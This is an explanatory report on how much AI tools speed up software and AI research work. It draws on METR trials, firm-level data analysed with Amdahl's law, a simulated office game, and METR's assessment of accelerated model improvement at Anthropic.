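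People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not choose a task that suited their model, and they had no reason to drop out over an unwelcome random assignment.

The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so the speedup over working without AI could be smaller or larger. If people with Opus 4.6 are twice as fast on this task as people without AI, people with Fable 5 are about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, people with Fable 5 would be about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI. METR would have to add a group without AI to measure that speedup, and some people might again refuse to join it.

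The task also suits agents well because a computer can measure the script's running time after every change. The gap between the models could be quite different on a research task without such a measurement. METR counted active human time, so the 4.4 hours exclude any time when the agent worked alone.

### Why tasks that people hand over show larger gains

The results are easier to compare as speedups, alongside who chose the tasks.

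| Study | Who chose the tasks | Source of the time without AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with early-2025 tools | Developers, before a coin flip | Developers' records | 0.84 |
| Follow-up trial | Developers, before a coin flip | Developers' records | 1.22 for returning developers, 1.04 for new ones |
| Claude Code transcripts | Staff, when they opened Claude Code | Language-model judge | 1.5 to 13 |
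| Survey of technical workers | Respondents, in their normal work | Respondents' memory | 3 in speed, 1.4 to 2 in value |
| Codex contributors | Contributors, in their normal work | Three language-model judges | At least 3 on 8.2% of days, if a day has eight hours |
| Robotics engineers | Head of the team | Timed by a researcher | Fewer tasks finished with the agent |
| Fixed research task | METR | None | 1.8, compared with an older model |

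The large figures come from studies where people decided what to give the AI. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With an agent, they would take 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 hours, including checking and repair. Using the agent for all five would take 15.5 hours instead of 20, a speedup of 1.3. A developer who can tell in advance which tasks suit the agent gives it the first three and does the other two by hand. Those three take 4.5 hours instead of 12, so a study of the agent's transcripts, which cover only those tasks, finds a speedup of 2.7. All five tasks together take 12.5 hours instead of 20, a speedup of 1.6.

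Now suppose the developer also has the agent build a dashboard, which takes two hours instead of 40. The speedup in the transcripts rises to 8, because 52 hours of estimated work took 6.5 hours. If nobody needed the dashboard, the developer has spent 14.5 hours on work that would have taken 20 by hand, and the useful speedup falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

The follow-up trial has some direct evidence that developers can pick tasks that suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the trial's data and found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before the coin flip, so the outcome couldn't have influenced them. The highest estimate for any developer was 25%, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates tends to be exaggerated, so that developer's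 real gain may have been smaller.

A 12% gain is far below the savings in the transcripts. Part of the difference may be real, since developers kept the tasks with the largest expected gains out of the trial, and METR's staff had newer models. The rest may come from the judge's high estimates of human time and from work that nobody would have done by hand. No study has separated these effects.

A trial could measure the speedup on tasks that developers would hand to an agent by asking them to mark those tasks first, then randomly assigning each one to be done by the agent or by hand. But researchers would have to pay developers to do half of the tasks by hand. For 100 tasks of twenty hours each, at the $150 an hour that METR paid in 2025, that half alone would cost $150,000.

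## Why a faster task speeds up a project or firm by less

Developers who save hours by giving tasks to an agent still have to attend meetings, agree on designs and wait for approvals. The work that AI doesn't shorten limits how much faster the whole project can go. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives this limit if the rest of the work stays the same.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on several of them at once. The same reasoning applies to people's work. Suppose a project takes T hours without AI, and a share c of that time goes on coding. Coding takes cT hours and everything else takes (1 − c)T. If AI makes the coding k times as fast, the coding takes cT/k hours and the whole project takes (1 − c)T + cT/k. Divide the old total by the new one, and T cancels:

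overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

With c = 0.3 and k = 10, the bottom of the fraction is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, so the project goes 1.37 times as fast. Raising k to 60 increases the project's speedup only to 1.42. Even instant coding would increase it only to 1.43, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before.

| Share of time spent coding | k = 2.8 | k = 10 | k = 60 | Instant coding |
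|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 5.26 | 8.70 | 10.00 |

The three shares are assumptions, since the true share differs a lot between jobs and companies. With k = 60, coding would have to take up 51% of a project's time for the project to go twice as fast, and 92% for it to go ten times as fast.

If c includes the time people spend checking and repairing code, k has to be the delivered speedup. The first column uses 2.8, the delivered speedup in the twenty-hour example when half the attempts fail. At that value, a project that is 60% coding goes 1.63 times as fast, rather than the 2.44 times that the run speedup would give.

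### Coding and output at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches a firm's output. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar entries and progress on assigned tasks, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

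Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted one with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't. For example, if pull requests rose by 30% at the adopters and by 7% elsewhere, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly 23 percentage points. The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The estimate would still be biased if firms rushed those steps when they expected a busy year.

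They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code as a person types, and at agents.

| Measure of coding | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents were statistically significant, but the only significant effect of assistants was on commits. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools. If only half of a firm's engineers used agents and accounted for the entire gain, their code output would have risen by about 60%.

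Chen and Stratton measured output by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program, and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

Counting issues could miss a gain if each issue had become bigger. To check this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. Employment didn't fall noticeably either. For agents, the estimates rule out a drop of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, though a drop of up to 13.8% in engineering staff remains possible.

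Amdahl's law could explain the gap between code and output by itself. If coding became 30% faster and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than 12% wherever coding took up less than about 46% of the work. But after firms adopted agents, reviews also took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both the amount of code and its quality, and either can overload the reviewers. Suppose a team has five people writing code and three reviewing it. The writers produce 100 changes a week at two hours each. A review takes an hour, and a fifth of the changes need a second one, which takes up all 120 of the reviewers' weekly hours. If agents raise the number of changes to 123 and the share needing a second review to 30%, the reviewers can finish only 92 changes a week, and another 31 pile up. If the team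 then moves about half of one person's time from writing to reviewing, it finishes about 109, so a 23% gain in coding raises output by 9%.

These results describe the tools firms had by early 2026, when even the earliest users of Claude Code had used it for little more than a year. Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the new version covers 445 million events and 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, and that it supports Woodruff's own argument that developers can't read code as fast as their companies now produce it.

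### When the mix of work changes

The extra reviewing shows that the other work doesn't necessarily stay fixed, as Amdahl's law assumes. The formula can allow for this with one more number, g, the factor by which the other work grows or shrinks:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − c) · g + c/k)

Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time (c = 0.3) and becomes 60 times faster (k = 60). The project then speeds up by a factor of 1.42, but only 1.18 if the other work grows by 20% (g = 1.2). If coding takes only 10% of the time and the other work grows by 20%, the project takes longer than before, even if coding is instant.

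People can also spend the time they save on more coding, like the researcher in the earlier example who kept coding for half of the week. Someone who still codes for 12 hours of a 40-hour week (c = 0.3), but ten times as fast, does 148 hours' worth of work in that week. That is 3.7 times as much as before, far above the ceiling of 1.43.

The size of the real gain depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. A bank that changes its payment system needs the same legal approval however quickly someone writes the code, so extra code doesn't get the change out sooner. A researcher who can build five prototypes in a morning, however, may need fewer meetings to choose between them. Economists often describe this second case with the kind of formula used in the earlier square-root example, where multiplying coding by k multiplies value by k to the power c. With c =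 0.3, tenfold coding doubles the value of the week and sixtyfold coding multiplies it by 3.4. Value has no ceiling under this formula, but the returns to extra coding diminish quickly.

Chen and Stratton's results can't show which formula is more accurate. For a 30% gain in coding speed and c = 0.3, Amdahl's law gives an overall gain of 7% and the other formula gives 8%. The two formulas give substantially different results only when k is large.

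Running agents in parallel raises k but not the ceiling on the project's speedup. If ten agents share the coding and raise k from 60 to 600, a project that is 30% coding goes from 1.42 to 1.43 times as fast. Running projects in parallel helps more, because it increases how many get finished. If a project takes six weeks but needs only two weeks of a person's attention, that person can run three at once and finish three times as many, though each still takes six weeks. The limit is then how many projects one person can follow.

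Automating review as well as coding raises the limit on the overall speedup, because less of the work is left at human speed. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time and review takes 20%. If AI does both sixty times as fast, rather than coding alone, the overall speedup rises from 1.42 to 1.97, with a limit of 2. But people would have to stop checking the code themselves, and current AI reviewers aren't yet good enough to justify that for important software. Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that AI helps mainly at the start of development, before the steps that people lead, but that researchers expect better AI to help with those steps too.

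### A simulated office with 200-hour models

METR tried out a more extreme case in a game run by its researcher Thomas Kwa (2026). A manager and two researchers played themselves for two simulated working days, using imaginary AI models with a time horizon of about 200 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the best real models at the time. The imaginary models were also twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6. In the game, the rest of the world had only the real technology of February 2026.

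The players wrote down hour by hour what they and their agents were doing, and Kwa decided whether the agents succeeded. On clean, checkable tasks, the models had a 50% chance of success if the task would take a human 200 hours, and an 80% chance if it would take 40. For messier work, Kwa used judgement.

Most participants thought they had worked 3 to 5 times as fast as they would have with the real models of February 2026. Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated these estimates. Using the lower figure, Kwa calculated that speed is proportional to the time horizon raised to the power 0.39, so doubling the horizon would make the staff about 31% faster.

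Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as someone had them, so the players spent their time understanding results or checking work. On the second day, one researcher spent all their time working out what the other two players' agents had built. Agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined metric. The players therefore had to plan their projects so that such a task was ready each evening.

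Kwa also sketched how a future METR study of AI sabotage might go. The study would take about 42 days, and the agents would work for about 8 hours of that time, not counting the tests they run on other models. In one three-hour stretch, an agent would write the test software and the tasks and set up the experiments. That work would have taken more than two weeks in 2024, or 80 working hours, so this step would be at least about 27 times as fast. But the whole study would take 42 days instead of about 56, so it would be only 1.33 times as fast.

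If the agents worked instantly, the study would save 8 of its roughly 1,000 hours, less than 1%. Most of the time goes to steps that involve other people or long computations, including 14 days in which an AI company reviews the findings before publication. Dropping that review would make the study 1.5 times as fast.

The players' estimate of 3 to 5 is much higher than 1.33, but it measures how much work people get through in two days, possibly on several projects, while 1.33 measures the time until one project is finished.

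People would probably find ways to avoid some of the waiting. Kwa expects researchers to start long experiments before they know whether the project needs them. Tom Cunningham, who played in the game, suggested having agents predict what reviewers would say or how a survey would turn out. Researchers could then revise a draft several times before sending it to anyone. This would save time only if the predictions were fairly accurate, and the company's 14-day review would still have to happen.

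### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI companies have more reason than most companies to remove such delays, and more AI to help them do it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

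METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

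Unreleased models affect this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. That explanation no longer fits when unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The redactions can affect even the headline figure. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026),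 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis behind this finding is redacted. But Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes a researcher METR interviewed as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Both can be true, because a company can buy more compute and AI may start to supply more of the ideas. For that researcher, though, speeding up coding further would make little difference.

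#### How fast the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress requires making researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The argument works backwards in three steps.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If progress from compute keeps its old pace, progress from better methods has to more than double its pace for overall progress to go twice as fast. Cotra estimates that it has to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that better methods supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. Because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3 times.

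Researchers also need compute for experiments to find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. Discovering methods 2 to 3 times as fast would take 4 to 9 times as much labour if compute stayed the same.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the total speedup of researchers at tenfold, as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

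Under the same assumptions, researchers who did all their work sixty times as fast would find better methods about 7.7 times as fast, since 7.7 is roughly the square root of 60. If those methods supply half to two thirds of progress, the models would improve about 4.4 to 5.5 times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. A sixtyfold speedup on coding tasks alone would do much less.

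The tenfold figure depends heavily on what happened to experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute a weight of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, AI's help to researchers explains only 55% of what METR attributed to it, which lowers its share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

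Extra compute would also lower Cotra's estimate. If labour and experiment compute both grow threefold, discovery goes three times as fast without a ninefold gain in labour. Researchers would then need to be only 2 to 3 times as fast, plus some extra speed to make up for the harder ideas. Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could get more compute without paying steeply rising prices. If it couldn't, the true figure is closer to Cotra's.

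There are other reasons to doubt a tenfold gain. By Amdahl's law, doing part of their work sixty times as fast makes researchers ten times as fast overall only if that part used to fill 92% of their time. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was making its staff even four times as fast at everything they did, though models have improved a lot since then. The twelvefold figure from Anthropic's own staff adds little support, since people often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question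 framing.

The gain is large even at the low end. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A doubling in how fast the models improve is much stronger evidence of a real gain, because the research aims to produce better models, although METR cautions that the link between benchmark scores and broader ability is uncertain.

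The firms Chen and Stratton studied gained far less than Anthropic, at most 12% in output, but they had older tools, which many of their engineers may hardly have used. Anthropic's research also suits AI better than most companies' work, because a benchmark or a training measurement can often show whether a change helped. When its researchers run short of compute for experiments, Anthropic can buy more or take some from other uses. A software firm short of reviewers has to hire or reassign people, who then need time to learn the code.
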